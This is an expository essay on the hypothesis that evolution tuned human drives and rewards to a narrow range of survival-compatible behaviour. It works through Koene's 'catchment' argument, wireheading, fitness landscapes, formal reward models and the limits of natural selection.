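# Are evolved reward systems tuned to a narrow range of survival-compatible behaviour?

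## The claim and how it can be tested

The narrow-range hypothesis holds that natural selection has fitted people's drives and rewards to a small range of behaviour that keeps them alive and reproducing, and that a person whose motives moved far outside this range would undermine their own survival or reproduction. This matters to anyone who hopes to alter the brain, because a treatment could work as planned and still leave the patient wanting the wrong things. The hypothesis is also part of a broader question in biology about how closely the things an animal wants match the things that help it leave descendants.

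People interested in human enhancement discussed the idea in 2010 and 2011 under the name "catchment area". The fullest discussion is a short essay, *The Darwin Escape*, posted on 26 July 2011 on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival. The post is credited only to an organisation, carboncopies.org, but the foundation's *About* page for Randal Koene lists it as his. Koene is a computational neuroscientist who promotes whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's operations into another medium such as a computer. He hoped that people could one day change their mental capabilities, and even their rewards, and survive the change.

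Koene credits the worry to Suzanne Gildert, then at the quantum computing company D-Wave, and to her talk "Pavlov's AI: What do superintelligences REALLY want?". The programme of *Humanity+ @Caltech*, a transhumanist conference held on 4–5 December 2010, lists them both in the same Sunday morning session. Koene says she worried that catchment might make any significant modification of the human mind impossible. He does not say who coined the term "catchment".

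As he reconstructs the claim, a basic set of drives and rewards underlies rational planning and learned skill, and their only purpose is genetic survival. On this view, wealth, fame, love and scientific understanding are all means to that end. The behaviours that have allowed long-term survival form a narrow distribution, so anyone who strays too far from the norm begins to act against their own survival. Koene (2011) had put the point more strongly three months before the essay, in *Embracing competitive developments*, where he suggested that human intelligence may be so finely balanced that "most modifications could endanger survival".

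### Rewards, fitness and what a motive is for

A reward system is the set of brain circuits that make an animal want, like or avoid certain outcomes and learn from them. In mammals, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, while loops between the cortex and the striatum learn more flexible goals that serve those needs. Learning from reward does not require a large brain. Tomasik (2014), an essayist on the ethics of suffering, gives the example of a crayfish that learns to avoid the part of its tank where it tends to get shocks.

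In biology, fitness is the expected contribution of an individual or a trait to future generations through survival and reproduction. Because it is an expected value, one animal's good or bad luck doesn't change it. If animals with one version of a trait leave 2.0 surviving offspring on average and animals with another leave 1.9, the first version has higher fitness. Survival contributes to fitness only when it leads to reproduction, by the individual or by relatives who carry the same genes. Koene's essay is imprecise about this, since he describes drives as serving the survival of the individual, the tribe and the species all at once. A drive that helped the species but left its bearers with fewer offspring would ordinarily become rarer.

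A motive's biological function differs from how the motive feels. Someone eats a ripe fig because it is sweet. The liking for sweetness exists because ancestors who sought out energy-rich food left more descendants than those who did not. This doesn't mean the person eating the fig secretly aims to leave descendants. Tomasik likewise calls humans "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers" because they pursue concrete things such as comfort, company and their children's happiness, which served as proxies for fitness. Modellers represent such proxies as a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number that a learner tries to increase.

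Because reward is a proxy, an individual can obtain the signal directly, without the outcome it was meant to track. This is called wireheading. Koene takes the word from Larry Niven's science fiction, where people live only to stimulate their own brains. The computer scientist Yampolskiy defines it as direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre, but Tomasik also counts drugs that mimic natural pleasure signals. Under either definition, wireheading lowers fitness, since an addict who cares more about the next dose than about food or sex is less likely to pass on genes.

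Why, then, do animals not wirehead all the time? Tomasik offers several reasons. Most animals do not know how to do it. Where a drug is common in the environment, selection will in time favour animals that find it less rewarding. Boredom and satiety also protect, because without them an animal could go on exploiting one source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst. His last reason applies to creatures that can foresee the result, and he illustrates it with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would make its user believe that all was well with them and their family. In Tomasik's simplified arithmetic a parent's values might be

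value = 1 × own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness.

The machine raises the first term and leaves the children without a parent. Someone who judges the machine by the values they hold before entering it will therefore stay out, even though they would be perfectly content inside. Tomasik calls his argument speculative, and it plainly fails for people who become addicted without making such a calculation. Still, it is a reason to think that being able to reach one's own reward signal does not have to lead to wireheading.

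Drugs are also a case of mismatch, a difference between the conditions in which a motive evolved and those in which it now operates. In *Predictive regulation and human design*, the neuroscientist Sterling describes a wider mismatch. He argues that selection favoured organisms that used energy efficiently, with a brain that predicts the body's needs and adjusts supplies in advance. Boundless consumption in rich countries, he argues, now challenges all these mechanisms. Some of this regulation works around a set point, the level at which the body tends to keep a variable such as stored energy.

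### Three claims in one

The narrow-range claim joins three propositions that need separate evidence:

- **Narrowness:** only a small range of behaviour is compatible with survival and reproduction.
- **Tuning:** selection has set drives and rewards so that they keep behaviour within that range.
- **Self-defeat:** someone whose motivation leaves the range loses their life, their offspring or their own goals.

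The range of behaviour compatible with survival can be narrow even if evolution has not tuned reward systems to it. Few ways of behaving will keep a person alive through an Antarctic winter, but human drives did not evolve in Antarctica. People who winter there rely on training, equipment and rules.

Evolution can also tune a motive closely where the range of survival-compatible behaviour is wide, so finding a motive near its best value is only weak evidence that shifting it would be dangerous. Suppose a bird raises the most chicks if it makes ten feeding trips an hour, and birds making eight or twelve raise 1 per cent fewer. Over enough generations, in a large population, selection on that small difference can bring the average urge to feed close to the level that produces ten trips. But if the loss grows with the square of the distance from ten, as it roughly does near the top of a smooth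 curve, a bird making only five trips still raises about 94 per cent as many chicks as the best.

Self-defeat does not require narrowness or tuning. A newly invented drug could produce a craving that wrecks its users' plans even if most behaviour were survivable and selection had left the reward system crude. Narrowness and tuning together also do not guarantee self-defeat. A man who lost all sense of thirst would lose a motive that keeps him within a narrow range, but he could survive by drinking at fixed hours. Habit, reasoning or other people can sometimes make up for a missing motive.

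"Self-defeat" can mean losing one's life, leaving no descendants or failing in one's aims, and one can happen without the others. A monk who keeps his vow and lives to ninety leaves no offspring, but he loses neither his life nor his aims. A gambler with four grown children may have done well in terms of fitness while ruining everything he wanted for himself. A mother who dies getting her children out of a fire achieves her aim, and her genes may fare better than if she had stayed outside. The Lifeboat Foundation essay is mostly about loss of life, though when Koene exempts a suicide that serves the tribe or the species, he shifts to something like the loss of descendants. Someone considering a change to their own brain is likely to care much more about staying alive and achieving their aims than about leaving descendants.

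### Peaks, hills and plateaus

Koene frames the question in terms of a fitness landscape, a map on which positions represent traits and height represents fitness. He asks whether the landscape of human behaviour resembles a Himalayan ridge with sharp peaks and steep cliffs, rolling hills, or a chain of connected high plateaus. A small change in motivation would be disastrous on a sharp peak, whereas a person on a plateau could change a great deal without losing fitness.

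The first two shapes can be written as one curve. Under stabilising selection, that is, selection that favours intermediate values of a trait over both extremes, a standard formula for fitness is

w(z) = exp(−(z − θ)² / 2ω²).

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, θ is the best value, ω is the width of the peak, and w is fitness as a fraction of the maximum. The width is meaningful only relative to how much the trait varies among people. If ω equals one standard deviation of the trait in the population, an individual one standard deviation from the best value loses 39 per cent of maximum fitness, and one at three standard deviations loses 99 per cent. If ω is five standard deviations, the losses are 2 per cent and 16 per cent. Both cases are stabilising selection, but only the first resembles the balance that Koene describes as precarious. A plateau needs a different formula, because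 fitness stays at its maximum up to some edge and then drops steeply.

To tell these shapes apart, researchers have to measure a motivational trait in many individuals and record their survival and number of offspring. A sharp peak would be easy to detect, because even ordinary differences between people would greatly reduce survival or reproduction. A gentle hill is much harder to distinguish from a plateau. Suppose people in a population have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A study would need about 22,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2 per cent difference in offspring between them at the 5 per cent significance level, which are the usual statistical standards.

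Ordinary variation also covers only the range of reward systems that people already have. Survival might barely vary within that range and still drop sharply just outside it. Evidence about where it drops has to come from individuals whom a mutation, an illness, a drug or selective breeding has pushed outside the range. The absence of some type of person proves little, because such people may have died or no mutation may ever have produced them.

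Traits also interact. In a hypothetical species, boldness might help strong animals win mates but get weak ones killed. A study of boldness alone might find no effect on fitness and report a plateau, when the real landscape is a ridge where boldness matches strength, with a drop on either side. This matters for brain modification because a change to one drive could be fatal alone but harmless when combined with a second change. A fitness landscape also applies to only one environment, so a motive that was ruinous among foragers may be harmless in a city.

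Koene does not claim to know which landscape is right. He says that the hypothesis "bears a heavy burden of proof" and raises several objections to it himself. Evolution is not an actual optimiser, so there is little reason to assume a delicately optimised state. People now live longer than they used to, which is new for the human mind. Individuals behave differently, yet most appear to function and survive. Some people take up extreme sports, which hardly seem optimal for survival. Human ancestors probably had somewhat different drives, and selection still led from them to us. Koene treats these objections as reasons to be cautious about extreme conclusions, not as a refutation.

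Koene himself concludes that if people made many modest modifications to their drives and rewards, some of the experiments would not end in catastrophe, and that the task is to find a process of experimentation with few failures. That claim is weak and consistent with his warning three months earlier. If 99 modifications in 100 were fatal, most would endanger survival and some would be survivable. A patient or surgeon needs to know what proportion of changes are safe and how to identify them in advance. The history of the species helps less here than Koene suggests, because countless individuals died early or left no offspring as selection produced the present human brain, and nobody could run a medical programme that way.

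### Does seeing through one's drives lead to nihilism?

The bleakest passage in the essay needs no surgery at all. Koene suggests that merely understanding the origin of one's drives could be dangerous. His reasoning has four steps:

1. All human goals are means to genetic survival.
2. That survival serves no universal purpose.
3. A person who recognises this sees that their drives have no meaning beyond it.
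4. Such a person risks a nihilistic course that would probably end in their death, by their own hand or otherwise.

The problem is that "purpose" changes meaning between the first step and the third. In the first step it means biological function, the effect that made a trait spread. In the third it means a reason for caring. A father who learns that parental love spread because it kept children alive learns something about the history of his love, but this doesn't show that he loves his daughter for the sake of his genes or give him a new reason to love her less.

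The origin of a desire can bear on its worth, but only when the desire rests on an assumption that knowledge of its origin can show to be false. A person who takes a craving for sugar as a sign that the body needs sugar should trust it less on learning that the craving developed where sugar was scarce. Someone who simply enjoys the taste makes no such assumption, so the craving's history gives them no reason to value the enjoyment less. To apply to every desire, Koene's argument would also need the premise that wanting something for its own sake always involves believing that the universe endorses it, but few people who want to see their friends, for example, hold any such belief.

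In an unsigned reply below the Lifeboat Foundation post, someone, apparently Koene, grants that organisms have "local purpose" but says that universal purpose is another matter. The argument therefore depends on the premise that local purposes count for nothing without a universal one. But if every purpose needs a further purpose to give it meaning, a universal purpose needs one too, and even a god's plan for the world would not be enough. If the chain can stop somewhere, it could stop at friendship or the wish to understand physics.

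The fourth step is a prediction about psychology, and Koene offers no cases to support it. Beliefs about why a drive evolved do not normally switch it off. A physiologist who knows why hunger evolved still gets hungry. Loss of meaning and loss of motivation often occur together in depression, but the loss of motivation may well come first. Even complete indifference would not logically lead to suicide, since a person to whom nothing mattered would have no more reason to die than to live. Tomasik is a counterexample. He accepts that his motives evolved because they spread genes, says that propagating his genes is "not the purpose of my life", and finds his purpose in other impulses that evolution happened to leave him with. This is weak evidence, because he is one writer reporting on himself.

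The idea that a single abstract thought can disable human drives is also in tension with the idea that selection fitted those drives closely to survival. A defender could answer that selection has not had time to prepare people for this thought, since Darwin published only in 1859, but the suspicion that human striving serves no final end is far older. It recurs throughout Ecclesiastes, which recommends eating, drinking and taking pleasure in one's work. A proper test would follow people before and after they came to accept an evolutionary account of their own motives, and compare their mood, activity and rate of suicide attempts with those of similar people who did not. It would exclude anyone already depressed at the start.

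Koene's abstract of April 2011 gives another version of the argument, in which the danger comes from a change in motivation rather than belief. He reasons that a thinking entity that can rewrite its own rewards has no fixed purpose, and may become catatonically passive, terminate itself, or lose in competition with entities whose rewards are firmly tied to survival. He infers that truly general superintelligent AI may be impossible. But an entity whose purpose can change still has a purpose at any given moment. If it judges each proposed change by its current values, it will turn down changes that would leave it passive or dead, just as a parent turns down the experience machine. A slower danger remains, because each of a thousand small changes might look acceptable by the values the previous change left, while the final values might be ones that the original person would have rejected outright,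 or that no longer keep anybody alive.

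## Mathematical models of the reward system that selection should build

Economists and neuroscientists have worked out mathematically which kind of reward system would lead an animal to leave the most descendants, given what it can learn in its lifetime and what it can only inherit. Their models describe where selection would end up with enough time, enough variation and a stable environment. Only data can show how close humans and other animals come to that result. The models still bear on the narrow-range claim, because even perfectly effective selection might not confine behaviour to a narrow range.

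### Why animals have preferences

An animal could in principle manage without preferences if it inherited a fixed response to every situation, as a newborn inherits the reflex to suck. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, show that this fails when conditions change too fast for selection to keep up. In their model, a forager divides her time among several foods and chooses where to look for each, and her rate of producing offspring depends on how much of each food she finds. If the chance of success at each place stayed the same for thousands of generations, selection could fix both her diet and where she looks for it. But selection is too slow to respond to a tree that fruits in one valley for one summer, while the forager can see the tree for herself. She does best if she inherits a ranking of diets, which economists call a utility function, and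 uses her own knowledge of the valley to reach the diet that ranks highest.

Robson and Robalino compare evolution to the owner of a firm who cannot watch the manager all day and so ties the manager's pay to profit. In biology, no one designs the incentive; it arose because foragers whose inherited preferences led to more offspring became more common.

The philosopher Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what actions use up and risk. A trip to a waterhole brings water but uses energy and time and exposes the animal to predators, and the trip's value depends on how thirsty the animal is. When many needs compete for the use of one body, a common measure of value makes the choice manageable. But measuring value also uses resources, and Spurrett notes that no organism ranks all its options completely and consistently. Sensors are fallible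 too, as when artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to detect sugar. Given these limits, theory predicts that a reward system will track the value of options well enough to be useful, but not exactly.

### Why animals want food and sex as well as offspring

The simplest utility function would be the number of offspring. An animal that wanted only offspring would eat when eating helped it to reproduce and would need no separate taste for food. Robson and Robalino argue that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Suppose option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while option B reverses these odds. An individual tries each option once and commits to whichever gave more, choosing at random after a tie. A gives more with probability 4/9 and the two tie with probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A with probability 4/9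 + 2/9 = 2/3 and to B, the worse option, with probability 1/3. Individuals born with a liking for A always choose it and average 5/3 offspring, against 14/9 for those who experiment. At these rates, the ratio of experimenters to the others would halve in about ten generations.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, generalise the argument by dividing the facts that matter for fitness into two kinds. Some stay constant over evolutionary time, such as the energy in fatty food or the help that sunlight gives the body in making vitamin D. Others are local, such as where the prey is this morning. Individuals are born ignorant of the constant facts, and selection cannot act on the local ones. Under certain assumptions about how the two kinds of information combine, the best inherited utility function has a simple form:

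utility = offspring + a liking for the action itself,

where the constant facts determine the liking.

A small example shows how one liking can serve in many situations. Suppose a forager gains (s + t)x − x²/2 in fitness from x hours of collecting honey, where s = 4 is the lasting energy value of honey and t is how promising today's signs are. Her best choice is x = s + t. If she cares only about offspring and knows nothing of honey's energy value, she treats s as 0. On a day when t = 2, she then collects for 2 hours and gains 10, whereas 6 hours would have gained her 18. If she also likes collecting honey at a rate of 4 per hour, she chooses 6 hours. On a poor day, when t = −1, the same liking leads her to collect for 3 hours, which is again the best choice.

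This supports one version of tuning, because tastes for food, warmth or sex should match the lasting effects of those things on fitness. It does not support a narrow range of behaviour, because preferences work better than fixed responses only where the best behaviour varies. An animal therefore inherits many of its goals and works out how to reach them. A hungry person, for example, can fish, farm or repair cars for a wage. The computer scientists Singh, Lewis and Barto make a similar separation by defining the optimal reward function as the one that leads a learner to the highest fitness.

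### Reward as the reduction of a need

A liking for food does not explain why an animal stops eating. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a model that does. They describe the body's state as a list of variables, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point. The drive is the distance of the whole state from the set points:

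D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

Here hᵢ is the current value of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control how steeply the drive grows. An outcome K, such as a meal, changes the state from H to H + K, and its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose the only variable is stored food, with a set point of 10, and the drive is the squared distance from that point (n = 2, m = 1). An animal at level 4 has a drive of 6² = 36. If it eats 3 units, it reaches level 7, where the drive is 3² = 9, so the meal gives a reward of 36 − 9 = 27. At level 9, the same meal takes the animal past the set point to level 12, and the reward is 1 − 4 = −3. The reward is zero at level 8.5, so the animal learns to eat the meal below that level and leave it alone above it.

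If an animal's reward system always gave a reward of 3 for a 3-unit meal, whether the animal was at level 4, 9 or 40, it would never have a reason to stop eating, and hunger would give it no reason to search harder. The models also differ over large meals. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal at level 4 gets a reward of 36 from a meal of 6 units, 27 from one of 9 units and 0 from one of 12 units. They propose using this rise and fall to test their theory against models in which reward grows in proportion to meal size.

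Squared distance keeps the arithmetic simple, but Keramati and Gutkin need n > m > 1 to match how animals behave, since with m = 1 hunger and thirst have no influence on each other. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 2 units short of food and otherwise satisfied gets a reward of 4 from eating those 2 units. If it is also 3 units short of water, the same food gives a reward of √97 − √81, or about 0.85, which is almost four-fifths less. Real drives also compete in this way, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

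Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that it discounts future rewards, which means counting later rewards for less. Suppose the animal at level 4 can reach level 10 in two steps. One route passes through level 7 and gives a total reward of 27 + 9 = 36. Another drops to level 2 first and gives −28 + 64 = 36. Without discounting, the routes are equally good, although the second brings the animal closer to starvation. If the reward from the second step counts for 0.9 of its value, the totals become 35.1 and 29.6, and the animal takes the safer route.

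An animal cannot learn by experience that a body temperature of 45°C kills. To see whether the reward would keep a learner away from such extremes, Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time, at first at random. Every step away from the set point carried a punishment, so the agents tended to turn back, and none strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 steps. This comes close to what Koene describes, since the reward system holds the agent within bounds it has never tested. But these bounds apply to the state of the body, and a narrow range of internal states is compatible with a wide range of behaviour. People keep their temperature within a few degrees by huddling, wearing furs, lighting fires or installing central heating. The result also depends on small steps, which give the agents a gradual warning that an animal walking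 off a cliff would not get.

In Sterling's account of predictive regulation, anticipating a need is more efficient than correcting an error afterwards, so internal clocks switch on the liver before meals and the muscles before exercise. Keramati and Gutkin's model also produces anticipation. It reproduces the results of an experiment in which Mansfield and Cunningham gave animals a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin say that theories of predictive regulation treat such anticipation as a reflex, whereas their model allows an animal to learn a new action, such as pressing a lever for heat. But Sterling's account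 also includes learning from better-than-expected outcomes, so the two accounts are closer than this suggests, and in both, what an animal wants changes with what it expects to need.

The model's reward signal can also be wrong, because an animal cannot wait for digestion to find out how much a meal has helped and must estimate the benefit from taste and smell. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories, and why food injected into a vein does not reward them. Keramati and Gutkin represent very palatable food by adding a bonus T that does not depend on need. In the example above, with T = 12, eating 3 units at the set point gives a reward of −9 + 12 = 3, so the animal overeats. At level 13, another meal would give 9 − 36 + 12 = −15, so it stops. In their simulations, agents with access to such food also settled above the set point instead of eating without limit.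 An imperfect reward system can therefore produce an error that stays moderate and stable.

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated bodily variable. It leaves out social rewards and novelty, and they note that parents sometimes sacrifice their own bodies for their young. The goals Koene lists, such as fame or scientific understanding, have no obvious set point.

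### A happiness signal with limited precision

The economists Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for comparing actions. In their 2005 draft, happiness has a maximum and a minimum, because a brain is finite, and a person cannot tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. The problem is how to spread this limited range of happiness over the possible outcomes.

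Suppose a gatherer's happiness runs from 0 to 1 and she notices only differences above 0.05. One grove yields 44 fruits on average and another yields 40, and the harvest at each varies by luck with a standard deviation of 10. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 fruits, her average happiness at the two groves would differ by 0.04, and she could not tell which was better. Suppose instead that her happiness is 0 below 44 fruits and 1 at 44 or more. Her average happiness then equals her chance of reaching 44, which is 0.50 at the better grove and 0.34 at the other. She can notice this difference of 0.16, so she chooses the better grove.

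Rayo and Becker prove that a single step of this kind is best in their model. As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks towards zero, the best place for the step approaches the output a person can expect from acting as well as possible.

The gatherer's happiness is now sensitive only within a narrow range of outcomes, but she can reach those outcomes in any way. She may climb the tree, shake it or throw stones at the fruit, and she will be happy if she gets enough. The sensitive range also has to move. In a rich season, when the groves yield 84 and 80 fruits, she would almost always reach 44 at either one, so a step in happiness at 44 would no longer help her choose. Rayo and Becker therefore let the reference point follow anything that predicts output. A person's own past results shift it, which produces habituation, and their peers' results shift it too, which produces envy. If a neighbour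 becomes rich and stays rich, the envy fades as the gap becomes familiar. Because the sensitive range moves with a person's circumstances, even a large change does not leave them outside it permanently.

The abrupt step depends on strong assumptions. Rayo and Becker get smooth S-shaped curves instead if extreme happiness or unhappiness strains the body. The step also becomes more gradual if the person knows things about the task that an inherited signal cannot encode.

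Nick Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, derived a smoother variant for a person who compares options drawn at random from what the environment offers. In this model, happiness rises in many small, equal steps, and the problem is where to place them along the range of outcomes. If f(x) is how often outcomes of size x occur, the slope of happiness at x should be proportional to f(x) to minimise the number of wrong choices. But confusing two nearly equal options reduces fitness only slightly, so to minimise the total loss of fitness, the slope should be proportional to f(x)^(2/3). Happiness should then be four times as steep around an outcome that is eight times as common as another. It stays somewhat sensitive to rare outcomes, so the zone has no hard edge.

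### Many rewards, one best behaviour

Rayo and Becker's argument for a particular shape of happiness depends entirely on the limits of perception. Without them, they note, any happiness function that rises somewhere and never falls as output grows would lead to the same choice. The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) proved a more general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a learner. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and whenever the learner moves from s to s′ add

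F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. The best behaviour stays the same whatever the potentials are. Along any path the extra rewards cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which no choice can change. Since the potentials can take any values, infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour.

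Suppose γ = 1 and a pool has a potential of 10, while everywhere else has a potential of 0. An animal gains 10 when it arrives at the pool and loses 10 when it leaves, so walking back and forth earns it nothing. If it got the bonus without the loss, walking back and forth could become its most rewarding behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that only additions with this cancelling form are guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour in every environment.

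Keramati and Gutkin's theorem follows almost at once. If H′ is the state after H, their reward can be written as

D(H) − D(H′) = [D(H) − γD(H′)] − (1 − γ)D(H′).

The bracket is a shaping term with potential −D, so it does not change which behaviour is best. The remaining term is a continual penalty proportional to the distance from the set point. An animal that enjoys relief from hunger should therefore behave the same as one that feels only distress in proportion to its hunger, if both learn perfectly.

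This undermines any inference from narrow behaviour to narrow motivation. Even if only one way of life were survivable, infinitely many reward functions would support it, and some large changes to a person's rewards would leave their best course of action unchanged. This doesn't show that most changes are harmless, because a random change will rarely cancel exactly. Some changes that don't cancel are also harmless because the best option was far ahead, but a small change can reverse a choice between two options with almost equal rewards. The theorem also describes only learners that have already found the best behaviour. Reward functions that favour the same behaviour can differ in how quickly an animal learns it, and with some of them it might die before learning which berries are poisonous.

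Adding the same constant to every reward also seems to leave a learner's best behaviour unchanged if its lifespan is fixed. Tomasik makes this argument in a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. For a creature that can end its own life, the general level of reward matters as well as the differences between options. For example, a learner that gets −1 at every step and can stop at any time for a reward of 0 does best to stop at once. With 2 added to the reward for every step it continues, it does best never to stop.

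### Pain as a check on learning

Gwern describes learning at two levels. The outer level, such as bankruptcy for a company or death for an animal, is slow but impossible to cheat. Bankruptcy gives managers a single piece of information about millions of decisions, which is far too little to learn from. They rely instead on a faster inner level, such as targets for the number of customers, which can badly mislead them. An animal that learns from the rewards it expects can be misled in the same way. Gwern proposes that pain acts something like the outer level within a single lifetime, because it keeps signalling damage to the body however good the animal's plans look.

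A signal milder than pain may not be enough to stop harmful behaviour. Gwern imagines a mind that feels pleasure as it runs across burning sand because it expects to reach water. If its plan is wrong, it has nothing to make it stop. His best evidence comes from Paul Brand, a surgeon who spent years developing gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure for people whose nerves had been deadened by leprosy or diabetes. His patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the devices gave electric shocks instead, Brand saw patients switch them off, do the dangerous thing and switch them on again.

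People can act against pain, as when they accept a vaccination or, in an extreme case, cut off a trapped hand, but they cannot decide not to feel it. Gwern's account also fits the injuries of people born unable to feel pain. It gives a good reason to expect that a switch for turning off pain at will would be self-defeating, in the sense of causing injury and early death, but no reason to expect the same from a change in someone's love of music or desire for fame. It also does not show that selection has set the strength of pain well, since chronic pain can last long after it has stopped being useful.

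### Where the set points come from

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) criticises set-point theories because they "defer to evolution for the origins of the setpoints". Keramati and Gutkin treat the set point, n and m as free parameters that evolution determines. This matters little for a theory of how a hungry animal learns, but it is a serious gap if the theory is used to argue that reward systems are tuned to survival-compatible behaviour. Animals with set points of 10 and 30 would both learn to reach their targets, even if 30 were fatal. The model shows that a reward system can hold a body at a target, but it assumes that the target is compatible with survival.

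Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that a single reward can represent an animal's needs. They argue that a drive is more like a condition to satisfy than a quantity to maximise, because bodily variables have lethal limits. Suppose foraging in the open carries a 2 per cent daily risk of death, hiding carries none, and an animal must keep its average daily risk to at most 1 per cent. It gets the most food within that limit by foraging on half of the days. No single reward can make this mixture better than both always foraging and always hiding.

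If drives are conditions of this kind, the fitness landscape of motivation looks more like a plateau with an edge than a sharp peak, because an animal that already meets a condition gains nothing by meeting it more exactly. However, the example assumes a fixed limit on risk, and natural selection sets no such limit. Hunger and a 2 per cent risk of death both lower the expected number of offspring, so their effects are measured on the same scale, and the landscape could still have a sharp peak.

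## Does natural selection tune motives finely?

The models of reward describe the motives that selection would build if it always reached the best available setting. Koene's first objection to his own hypothesis is that evolution is not an actual optimiser. His reasoning is that motives become finely tuned only where some process reliably finds the best setting and keeps them there, and that natural selection is not such a process. He concludes that there is little reason to expect a delicate balance in human motives.

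Natural selection can bring a trait close to its best value even though, as biologists agree, it has no foresight. This holds even if fitness is not a target of evolution at all, as the writer Kaj Sotala argues. How finely selection tunes motives depends on how far each known limit on selection can keep them from their best values.

### Chance, mutation and delay

In a finite population some animals leave more offspring than others by luck alone, so the frequency of a gene variant changes at random from one generation to the next. Biologists call this genetic drift. If s is the fraction by which a variant raises or lowers fitness, chance largely decides the variant's fate when

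|s| < 1/(2Nₑ).

Here Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as in the real one. When Nₑ is 10,000, chance therefore outweighs selection for fitness differences below 0.00005, or five offspring in every 100,000.

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) puts the boundary at about 1/N, twice as high as 1/(2Nₑ), but the change is gradual around either figure. By the standard formula, a variant with an advantage of 1/(2Nₑ) is about 2.3 times as likely to spread through the whole population as one with no effect, and a variant with an equal disadvantage is still about 0.3 times as likely. Even a clearly useful mutation usually disappears while it is rare. Its chance of spreading is only about 2s, where s is its fitness advantage, so a mutation that raises fitness by 1 per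 cent is lost about 98 times in 100.

Gould and Lewontin add that when many genes influence a behaviour, selection on each may be so weak that many of them become fixed for a worse variant. But the combined error is usually small. On a bell-shaped fitness curve with a width of five standard deviations, a population whose average drive is 0.05 standard deviations from the best value loses about 0.00005 of its fitness. If the average drifts much further, selection starts to move it back. If fitness is instead equal across a range of drive strengths, selection does not correct drift within that range. Drift therefore makes a motive less finely tuned mainly where errors have little effect on fitness.

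Much random genetic change does not affect motives. The biologist Dawkins points out in *Constraints on Perfection* that the mutations biochemists call neutral have no visible effect on the body or behaviour. The number of these mutations does not show whether selection shaped visible traits.

Mutation also adds faulty copies of genes as fast as selection removes them. If one in 100,000 copies of a gene mutates each generation, and the faulty version lowers its carrier's fitness by 1 per cent, about one copy in 1,000 will be faulty at any time. With 1,000 such genes affecting the brain, the average person would carry two faulty copies. Selection can therefore keep the average strength of a drive near its best value while individuals still differ from that value.

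Selection also takes time. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, note that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years. They call the mutation recessive, which means it helps only people who inherit it from both parents, but the figure fits a mutation that helps people with a single copy. A recessive one would take about ten million generations, because very few people inherit two copies while it is rare. Stronger selection works faster. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has spread within the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, though only about 35 per cent of adults have it.

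### Linked traits and other animals' behaviour

One gene can affect several traits, so selection may keep a variant even though it makes one of them worse. The ε4 variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces diarrhoea in childhood. Bostrom and colleagues also mention that mice engineered for better memory turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Over long periods, other genes that cancel the harmful effect can evolve, so such links often only delay tuning.

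Development also ties traits together. The spandrels in Gould and Lewontin's title are the tapering spaces that form where a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, mosaics fit these spaces well, but nobody built the arches to make room for them. Bodies have by-products too. When breeders select mice for body size alone, a doubling of body weight brings a brain about 27 per cent heavier. Some motives may also be by-products. Pleasure in music, for example, might have come with a hearing system that selection shaped for voices, in which case selection never tuned the pleasure itself.

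Selection can also get stuck, because it cannot pass through a worse state to reach a better one. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the human appendix as an example. Losing it might have helped people before surgery existed, but a smaller appendix is more prone to appendicitis, so selection could not remove it gradually. A motive could get stuck in the same way if timid animals did well by hiding and bold ones by fighting, while those in between started fights and lost them.

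The best motive may also depend on what others do. In the hawk–dove game, a standard model of fights over food, animals meet in pairs at a patch of food worth 2 units of fitness. Two peaceful animals share it and get 1 each. An aggressive animal takes all 2 from a peaceful one, but when two aggressive animals meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4 through injury, for an average of −1. Aggression spreads until half the animals are aggressive, and both types then average 0.5. If all the animals were peaceful, they would average 1, but a single aggressive animal among them would get 2 and its descendants would multiply.

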